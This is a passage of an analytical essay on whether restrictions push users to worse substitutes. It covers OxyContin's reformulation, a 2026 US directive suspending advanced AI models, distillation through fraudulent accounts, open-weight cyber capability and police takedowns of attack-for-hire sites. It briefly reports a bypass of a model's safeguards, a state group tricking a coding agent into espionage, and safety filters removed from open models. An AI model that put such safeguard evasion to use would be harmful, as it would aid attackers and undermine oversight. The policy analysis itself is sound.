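Suppose a restriction leads *L* people to give up a product that kills a share *a* of its users each year. A share *s* of them switch to a substitute that kills a share *b* of its users, and the rest quit. The change in deaths per year is

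L × (s × b − a)

The restriction saves lives only if *s* is smaller than *a* / *b*. If the original product kills 2 users in 1,000 and the substitute kills 10, the break-even share is 20 per cent. For 1,000 people who give up the original:

| Share who switch | Deaths avoided | Deaths from the substitute | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | +3 |

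So even if half the users quit altogether, the restriction can more than double deaths. The formula works for any harm that can be counted, including misuse by people who switch from a restricted AI model to an open-weight one.

Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of users in treatment. After the reformulation, 33 per cent had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. Only 3 per cent said they had stopped using drugs. On these figures, about two thirds of the people who gave up OxyContin went to heroin, so heroin had to be only about one and a half times as deadly as OxyContin to cancel the gain. The share among all users was probably lower, because people in treatment are probably more dependent than most.

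The state comparison gives a second check on the net effect on deaths. Its estimate of 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage-point drop in misuse is equivalent to 3.1 more deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. The reformulation therefore reduced deaths overall only if the old pill had been killing its misusers at a higher rate than that. About 0.57 per cent of Americans misused it, so it would have had to cause more than 1.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year. All the opioids in its class, including hydrocodone and generic oxycodone, caused 3.2 per 100,000 a year in 2008–09. It seems unlikely that one brand caused more than half of those deaths, so a net rise in deaths looks more likely than a net fall. This calculation may understate the benefit, though, if the people who gave up the pill were mostly those who had been crushing it, since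 they ran the greatest risk.

### Was it the new pill or the shrinking supply?

OxyContin was only one of many pills on sale. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state between 2006 and 2014 were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. The number of tablets peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the reformulation. They tested whether the reformulation or this peak better explains when heroin and fentanyl began to account for a growing share of opioid deaths, and prescription pills for a shrinking one.

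The later date fitted better. With a six-month delay, it led by 3.1 points for prescription opioids and 3.8 for illicit ones, on a scale where a gap of two counts as meaningful. The data therefore support the reformulation date about a fifth as strongly as the later date for prescription opioids, and about a seventh as strongly for illicit ones. The difference is real but not overwhelming, and it depends on counting tablets. When the researchers counted shipments by strength instead, the peak moved to late 2012 and fitted worse than the reformulation date.

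A single state also has no comparison group, and some of West Virginia's pills apparently came from Florida's pill mills, so its shipment records would miss them. The national result does not depend on West Virginia. When Alpert and colleagues dropped Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, the effect on heroin deaths shrank only from 2.5 to 2.2 per 100,000.

Lundstrom and colleagues also cite an analysis that found that most people misusing OxyContin moved to generic extended-release oxycodone, and that falling prescriptions of the generic drug predicted later heroin and fentanyl deaths better than the reformulation did. If this is right, Purdue's monopoly mattered less than it seems, and some users switched first to generic pills and then, when those also ran short, to heroin. Either way, a cut in the supply of pills pushed dependent people towards something more dangerous. The dispute is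 over which cut caused most of this shift, so it bears more on Purdue's responsibility than on whether restrictions cause substitution.

Another objection is that many users would have switched to heroin anyway, because the move had already begun. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that date the move to before 2010, and heroin deaths had been rising slightly since 2007. Evans and colleagues found that, in surveys from 2004 to mid-2010, two thirds of people who had recently started heroin had already used painkillers recreationally. Heroin was also getting cheaper, from over $3,000 for a pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and Mexican suppliers had begun delivering to suburbs and small towns. An earlier start in all states does not explain why, after the reformulation,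 heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest, but it suggests that the new pill pushed people into a market that was already growing.

Dickson-Gomez and colleagues interviewed 148 people who used opioids in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin. Of these, 134 had started with prescription opioids, and 111 of them had moved on to heroin or fentanyl, mostly after 2010. In rural Kentucky only 9 of 20 had done so. Many described pills becoming scarce and expensive between about 2010 and 2016 as doctors prescribed less, which seems to fit a gradual fall in supply better than the effect of one reformulated pill. The researchers recruited their first participants through treatment and harm-reduction services, so these shares are weak evidence about users in general.

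Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, cite a study that found no significant effect of the reformulation on the number of people starting heroin. This finding conflicts with the death figures less than it appears to. Fewer than 1 per cent of recreational painkiller users in national surveys said they had ever tried heroin. A group that small could grow substantially without a survey detecting it, and heroin is deadly enough for a small group to add many deaths.

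### Deaths and crime in later years

The first studies covered the period only up to 2013 or 2014, before fentanyl had spread widely. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the same state comparison to 2017. States with more earlier OxyContin misuse had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and from cocaine, and this time total overdose deaths rose too.

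The value of *b* in the formula had gone up because the substitute became much deadlier after people switched to it. Those who moved to heroin in 2011 were still buying from illegal dealers when the dealers began mixing in fentanyl. The cocaine result fits this account. Cocaine deaths had responded little to the reformulation up to 2013, but by 2017 more than 70 per cent of cocaine deaths also involved a synthetic opioid.

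Over seven years, though, states can diverge for many reasons. East of the Mississippi, most heroin was a white powder, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the black tar heroin sold in the west. Rhode Island, Kentucky and West Virginia, which all had high OxyContin misuse, are in the east. Fentanyl might have reached them early even if Purdue had never changed its pill, so the estimates for later years are weaker evidence than the sharp break in heroin deaths.

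Zhao and Sun used the same method to look for harms other than overdose. They compared arrests, property crime, child maltreatment and food pantry use across states from 2001 to 2019. They report increases in two of these measures, drug arrests and motor vehicle thefts, and suggest that some heroin users stole to pay for the drug.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The study tested at least eight outcomes, and if the reformulation had affected none of them, eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. Theft for drug money should also show up in burglary and larceny, which are much more common than car theft. Arrests depend on police priorities, and the figures include marijuana arrests. The rise in drug arrests is plausible given the rise in heroin use, but the car theft result may be due to chance.

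### People who never start

Supporters of the new pill expected it to reduce deaths mainly by keeping people from becoming dependent. Somebody who has never crushed a pill has no withdrawal to relieve and little reason to look for a heroin dealer. The main beneficiaries of a restriction are people who would otherwise have become users later, while current users bear most of the harm.

This gain builds up slowly. In the last row of the table, half of the 1,000 people switch and the restriction causes 3 extra deaths a year. If it also stopped 200 people a year from starting, each of whom would have faced the old pill's annual risk of 2 deaths in 1,000, it would save 0.4 lives in the first year, 0.8 in the second and so on. The number saved each year would pass 3 in the eighth year, but the total saved would match the total lost only after 14 years. Recovery among the heroin users would shorten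 that time, and fentanyl would lengthen it.

Some of the 200 may start on heroin instead. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues cite research showing that, since 2005, a growing number of people have started with heroin rather than pills. The same article cites models of prescription monitoring that predicted heroin use and overdoses would rise at first, then fall as fewer people started. Overdose deaths instead kept rising and passed 100,000 in 2021, and the later fall in fentanyl deaths probably has other causes.

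The reformulation may still have protected new users, but this is hard to measure because nobody records the people who never start. Powell and Pacula used an indirect measure, the number of people entering drug treatment for the first time. This measure is slow because people can be dependent for years before they seek treatment, and it misses anyone who dies before then.

Alpert and colleagues think a pill that is harder to misuse would do more good in countries where opioid problems are just beginning. In the example, if only 100 people were already dependent on the old pill and the restriction still kept 200 a year from starting, it would cause 0.3 extra deaths a year and save 0.4 lives in the first year alone.

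## Limits on who may use the strongest AI models

Purdue could withdraw its old pill everywhere, but it could not control the supply of heroin. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse any request, but it cannot stop a rejected user from going to someone else's model.

### Four kinds of limit

The crudest limit is a regional block. OpenAI stopped accepting requests from China through its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own block to companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated. Identity checks are narrower. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models.

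Under vetted access, a company offers a capability only to customers it has approved. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The fourth limit is refusal. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and adds *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look like part of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who slightly tricks the classifiers then gets through only with requests of that kind. The classifiers also block programmers' ordinary requests when they look suspicious.

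### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either of them. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

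赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*, relays a Bloomberg report that the letter cited an unacceptable risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Earlier controls had covered chips and model files. Woodward and Rogoyski note that lawyers saw the letter as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. The government had generally not treated remote use of American software as an export, which is why Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad for so long.

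The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Woodward and Rogoyski cite more serious reports that the method exposed the model's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. The government has not published evidence that would show which account is right.

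Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An internet address or payment card suggests where a customer is but does not show citizenship. Many requests also come from other companies' software, and Anthropic cannot see which employee typed them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that firms with foreign staff would also have to control indirect use, such as through an internal tool that passes requests to the model.

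American customers therefore lost access along with foreign ones, and some businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. The order also cut off the vetted cyber defenders. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers but left the limits on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both. Fable 5 came back the next day. Customers had gone 19 days without it, after being able to use it for only three.

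In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, its next strongest public model. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The government could probably have obtained the same fix by asking for it, although the threat of keeping the models offline must have added urgency. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

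### Where Fable 5's users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. It tracked the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) of 297 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua could identify which model developers used because Anthropic's coding tool can label the work it helps produce with the model's name.

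During the three days when Fable 5 was available, 82.3 per cent of the first group's Claude-labelled pull requests named it. The share fell to 0.9 per cent during the suspension, when 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. Hardly any ban on drugs or alcohol has come close to that level of compliance, which took about a day to reach. But most users moved to Opus 4.8, the same company's next model down, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

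Losing the better model made little measurable difference to the developers' work. Projects accepted Fable 5 users' changes within seven days 1.4 percentage points more often when the model was available, with an interval from 1.4 points less often to 4.3 points more often. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. These totals include work without a Claude label, so they would have reflected a collapse in output among developers who switched to another company's models.

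Hua's measure of success is weak, though. Projects were already accepting more than 90 per cent of the changes, and in 95 per cent of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author accepted their own change. A better model could save its user hours of effort or produce cleaner code without raising the acceptance rate. Three days is also very little time to learn what a new model can do. The results are good evidence that users could carry on without Fable 5, but much weaker evidence that it was no better than the alternatives.

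Only 26.9 per cent of the group's labelled pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. Anthropic capped its use at half of most subscribers' weekly allowance through 7 July, then charged extra. Willison relays billing data from 70,000 companies showing that Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0 per cent of July spending on Anthropic models, and thinks Fable 5's cost made it less popular. The suspension may have broken some users' habits, but the price probably did more to reduce Fable 5's use.

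Users who left Anthropic altogether do not appear in the labelled figures. Zhipu, a Beijing company, launched an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 a day after the cut-off, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that businesses were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, looked for this shift on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. It concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers. Its own figures for shares of traffic fit that conclusion poorly:

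| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The middle column includes Fable 5's release, when curiosity probably raised Anthropic's share. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell 1.5 points, but its volume rose from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion *tokens*, the fragments of text that models process, because total traffic was growing. Most of GLM's gain seems to have come from other Chinese developers, whose models remained available. The five Chinese companies together held 66.8 per cent of the traffic before the directive and 65.8 per cent at the end of the month. A strong new model at a low price would have gained users that June anyway, and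 OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic.

The directive may hurt American companies more in the long run than through the traffic they lost that month. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. In June 2026, the French president similarly warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. The risk extends beyond one company, since Forkast reports that the US government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations.

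### Copying and reselling closed models

Blocked users can also reach a restricted model through someone else's account. Anthropic has made the most detailed claims about this. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of accounts. The Chinese government rejected the charge.

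All of these accusers have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic supports chip controls and presented its findings as a further reason for them, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the companies. The counts are still plausible, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach.

It is harder to judge how much the copying helped. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass its R1 model's reasoning ability on to smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges could therefore have taught a particular skill, but not a large model's general ability, which comes from trillions of words of other text. MiniMax's 13 million could have done much more. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

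If that is right, copying starts almost immediately after public release, and a regional block hardly delays it. Vetted access should delay it more, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query, and a few dozen approved organisations are much easier to watch than millions of accounts.

Ordinary users in blocked regions depend on resellers, who offer foreign models through their own services. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Customers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, identified 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had relied on, and tested three of them against the official versions. Results differed by as much as 47 per cent, and in about 46 per cent of the tests to identify the underlying model, the reseller's model did not match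 the one advertised.

The study covers only three services, and the largest gap it found may not be typical. But the team behind it has no obvious commercial interest in the result. It found that some buyers get a weaker model under a stronger one's name, much as heroin buyers were sold other substances. Counting accounts would miss this harm. The blocks therefore reduce real access by more than they reduce sales. Well-funded laboratories can more easily notice the substitution, so students, researchers and small firms probably bear most of the loss.

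### Open-weight models as a substitute for hacking

The limits on Mythos 5 are meant to keep advanced hacking ability from attackers, so their effect depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four to eight months in general ability. The lag in cyber skills, which AISI later tested directly, may be different.

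On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment on 23 July, and Woodward and Rogoyski report its results. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. The other test simulates an attack on a company network. Getting from the first break-in to the final goal involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

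| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the company network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary customer would run into refusals, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 may already be the better tool for an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's refusals. The ExploitBench score comes from a single set of 41 tasks, so it could be off by several points in either direction.

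A rough lag can be worked out from an earlier British result. The National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as those of 18 months before. If ability on the 32-step network grew at the same rate, the gap between 17 steps and 28.5 would take

18 × ln(28.5 / 17) / ln 6 = 5.2 months

to close. This probably understates the lag, because the leaders were close to the end of the exercise and had little room left to show how much better they were. The gap is certainly wider for writing new attacks on a browser, where Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome and the closed models did so about half the time.

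Running an open-weight model also requires hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. Few individuals own that much, but a state or a well-organised criminal group could rent it. Restricting closed models therefore still keeps a scarce skill from most attackers, but it no longer prevents a group with money from automating break-ins to weakly defended networks.

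Another advantage of closed models is that the company can see what users do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into carrying out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and that the group had got into a few of them. Neither the regional block nor the model's training stopped the group from using it, but Anthropic detected the campaign. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have been watching. By the net-harm formula used for OxyContin, moving attackers to a weaker model reduces harm, but by less if they also become harder to catch.

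### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh such measures. They observe that almost any restriction on misuse also prevents some good uses, and call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They measure it by multiplying two ratios:

(harm from misuse / value of use) × (share of harm prevented / share of value lost)

Their text inverts the second fraction in one place, but their equation has it as shown here. The product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction does more good than damage when the product exceeds 1. The second fraction measures how well targeted the restriction is.

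Suppose that misuse of a model does a tenth as much harm as its other uses do good.

| Restriction | Harm prevented | Value lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks suspicious requests | 60% | 2% | 3 |
| Switching the model off, no substitutes | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Switching it off, substitutes for lawful users only | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Switching it off, substitutes for everyone | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |

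Substitutes affect both columns. Hua found that developers carried on almost as before, which weakens the case against the June directive because lawful users lost little. But Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results, so an attacker would have lost little either, and the case for the directive is weaker too. If both are right, the directive was close to the last row. It would belong in the third row if the bypass had exposed Mythos-level skills, which Kimi K3 could not have replaced, but the evidence that would settle this is unpublished.

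Filters do better in the table, but malicious requests are very rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest, it will stop about 101 harmless requests for each malicious one. The filter is then worthwhile only if a misuse does more than 101 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. If blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and it delivers nine tenths of the value, that figure drops to about 10, provided the attacker gets nothing useful from the weaker model.

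Anderljung and Hazell also name three conditions that make a restriction on capabilities more likely to be warranted: later measures, such as policing or defence, are not enough; the possible harm is large; and a targeted restriction exists. They consider capability restrictions blunt because the developer usually cannot tell what a user will do with an answer. A question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's security staff. In 2023 they suggested that governments might extend the reasoning behind chip controls to trained models, as the Commerce Department did three years later.

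Vetted access to Mythos 5 meets the three conditions fairly well. Attacks on a hospital or a power grid can do great harm, defenders often patch too late, and the public keeps nearly all of the model's other uses through Fable 5. The directive clearly failed the third condition. A regional block falls in between, because it considerably burdens lawful users in China and seems to have stopped few of the organisations it targeted.

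None of this applies to a model once people have its files. Early users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. In another of Anderljung and Hazell's examples, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program, which then listed over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on an ordinary 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting such programs would still be worthwhile because fewer people could do harm, but they expect controls on ingredients and on companies that synthesise molecules to matter more for chemical weapons.

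### Using the delay

If open models follow closed ones by months, vetted access can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, though some researchers think that is enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2025 of an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. She argued that governments should use that time to strengthen defences rather than try to prevent the spread for good. The idea resembles the case for delaying nuclear programmes, except that the time is for preparing defences and the other side does not have to change its mind.

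A delay helps more when defenders work faster. If vetted companies find a flaw and publish a fix on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every two months, 35 per cent of the systems are still vulnerable after three months and 13 per cent after six. Doubling the delay from three months to six therefore cuts the number of vulnerable systems by almost two thirds. The extra three months achieves much less if organisations install fixes only once a year.

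There is good evidence that AI can help with the first part of this job, finding the flaws. According to Anthropic, a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the agent found it in time for it to be fixed before they used it.

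The evidence on the second part is worse. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Most attacks seen so far used old weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. A few extra months will not protect a firm that has ignored a fix for three years. Large technology companies will gain most from the delay, while small organisations with old systems may be no safer when it ends.

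The June directive worked against this purpose because it took Mythos 5 from the defenders too. They lost it for two weeks, about 8 per cent of a six-month lead. The first groups to get it back were American, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A foreign power company that wanted to check its own systems had no better option than an attacker abroad, who could wait for Kimi K3, which arrived a few weeks later.

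The lead could also grow or shrink for reasons outside American policy's control. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future open releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. That would give defenders more time but take away the models that many countries now regard as insurance against another American cut-off.

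## Police takedowns and court blocks of online services

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can block a user. Police and courts mostly act against services that other people run, and the operator of a closed website can often reopen it at a new address within a day. The best measurements of such closures cover sites that attack other computers for a fee, online drug markets, and sites that offer pirated films and music.

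### Attack-for-hire sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with so much traffic that it cannot serve anyone else. Sites called *booters* sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for 10 to 20 dollars a month. Police believe most customers are minors. Many want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and some have disrupted school exams.

Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured machines, which enlarges it and hides its source. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys that look like such machines and record the attacks that try to use them. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled the weekly number of recorded attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as a rising trend with a seasonal pattern. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, each of which began close to a police action,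 a court case or the closure of a forum.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentence in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentences in the Mirai attack case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
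| Seizure of 15 booter addresses and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the fall by its duration. On this measure, seizing 15 addresses at once prevented about five times as many attacks as seizing Webstresser. The forum closure prevented even more, although the police seized nothing. The forum's owner removed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent, so customers lost the place where they found and compared booters.

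The Webstresser closure took two weeks to have any effect. Several smaller booters disappeared with it, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands meanwhile rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The fall after the Mirai sentences was the deepest of the five, but it varied widely between countries, and other events were disrupting the market at the time. A smaller fall followed the vDOS sentence and lasted only three weeks. No visible fall followed the sentencing of another booter's operator in April 2017.

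The method has two weaknesses. The researchers found the falls first and then matched events to them, and with so many police actions and court cases in under three years, some would have coincided with a fall by chance. The last two weeks of every December in the data also lie inside one of the five periods, so the model has no Christmas without an intervention for comparison and cannot separate the effect of the police from an ordinary holiday lull. The differences between countries are better evidence of a real effect. The Webstresser closure significantly reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where booter operators have less to fear from Western police.

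*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers around the December 2018 seizures. It also found only a temporary fall in traffic, and one of the seized booters soon returned at a new address.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses four datasets to measure the effects, and estimates that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave. Converting the model's coefficients into percentages gives a wider range.

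| Data | Simple fall | Fall after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 44% | 39% |
| A second network of decoys | 50% | 43% |
| Alerts from the security firm Netscout, for the type of traffic booters mostly send | 30% | 16% |
| Totals that booters publish on their own sites | 18% | 13% |

The attacks returned to their old level within about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets.

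Even the first wave's effect is uncertain, because attacks also fell at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. With the same model, the estimated fall in 2021 is 37 per cent in the Cambridge data, almost as large as in 2022, and 18 per cent in Netscout's data, slightly larger than in 2022. The other two datasets show no significant fall in 2021. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimates are an upper bound on the police's effect.

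Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half within 19 hours. Two operators of the 23 that never returned advertised their sites or code for sale or looked for freelance work. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The first wave had apparently driven out the less committed operators and led the rest to prepare. Operators typically took eight hours to get a newly bought address working after the first seizure, and two hours after the second.

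The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took some of the business or that customers found other services. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves. Visits are a poor measure of business because some customers order attacks automatically. One customer's software was still sending hundreds of orders a day to a site months after the police had seized it.

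Payment companies can harm an online service in ways that moving to a new web address does not fix. When PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, a large booter, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The site probably stayed profitable anyway, until police arrested its operators.

### Warning the customers

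From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling young people in Britain who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets had been growing about 60 per cent as fast as attacks on American targets. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing and those on American targets grew faster. The comparison is useful because attackers seem mostly to choose targets in their own country. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

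The number of attacks stayed level instead of falling, which suggests that the adverts mainly deterred new customers and had little effect on existing ones. Growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end, as the next group of teenagers started searching. Supporters of the reformulated OxyContin pill had also hoped to deter new users, but the adverts did so at a tiny fraction of the cost and without pushing anyone towards a more dangerous product.

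However, six months of figures from one country are weak evidence. The campaign started around the time a British court passed sentence in the vDOS case, and Webstresser closed four months into it. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed effects, all short-lived.

In 2022 the NCA also set up fake booters. People who registered on them got a warning, and a few got a visit from the police. The fake sites drew 7,001 visits in two months, and on their busiest day had about a third as many visitors as the seized and returned sites combined. Then interest disappeared within about a week. The change in what people believe may last longer. Posts on the main hacking forum used to claim that booters were legal or that the police lacked the skill to act, but by 2023 they were more likely to mention arrest.

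Such warnings work best on people who don't know that they are breaking the law. Many booter customers don't realise this, but people who buy heroin online probably already know that it is illegal.

### Online drug markets

Online drug markets resemble ordinary shopping sites. Buyers reach them through Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses, pay in Bitcoin, and leave feedback on each seller. In November 2014, police in the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examines five large markets, including three that the operation closed. The researchers used copies of the sites that an independent researcher had saved about once a week, and estimated sales by counting feedback.

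Sales fell for nine weeks, including on the two markets that the police had left alone. Sales began rising again in January 2015 and soon appeared to be twice as high as before the operation. They had been growing quickly before November, so the recovery probably returned them to their earlier growth path. The saved copies were too incomplete for a formal statistical test, but gaps in the data are unlikely to explain a doubling.

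Sellers reacted more strongly than buyers. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 per cent were selling under a recognisable name on the two surviving markets four weeks later, and 8 per cent after 12 weeks. Some of the rest may have opened new accounts, and others may have gone back to selling in person. Buyers purchased from fewer dealers, presumably ones they trusted.

Prices did not rise, although *Risks and Prices* predicts that dealers will charge more when arrest seems more likely. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni suggest that the remaining dealers may have thought their risk unchanged, or may have kept prices steady to hold on to customers. Dealers may also have sent smaller or weaker packages at the old price, as fentanyl dealers may have done after 2023, but the listings would not show this. A simpler explanation is that the two surviving markets offered as many products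 as before, so buyers never faced a shortage.

### When the police run the shop

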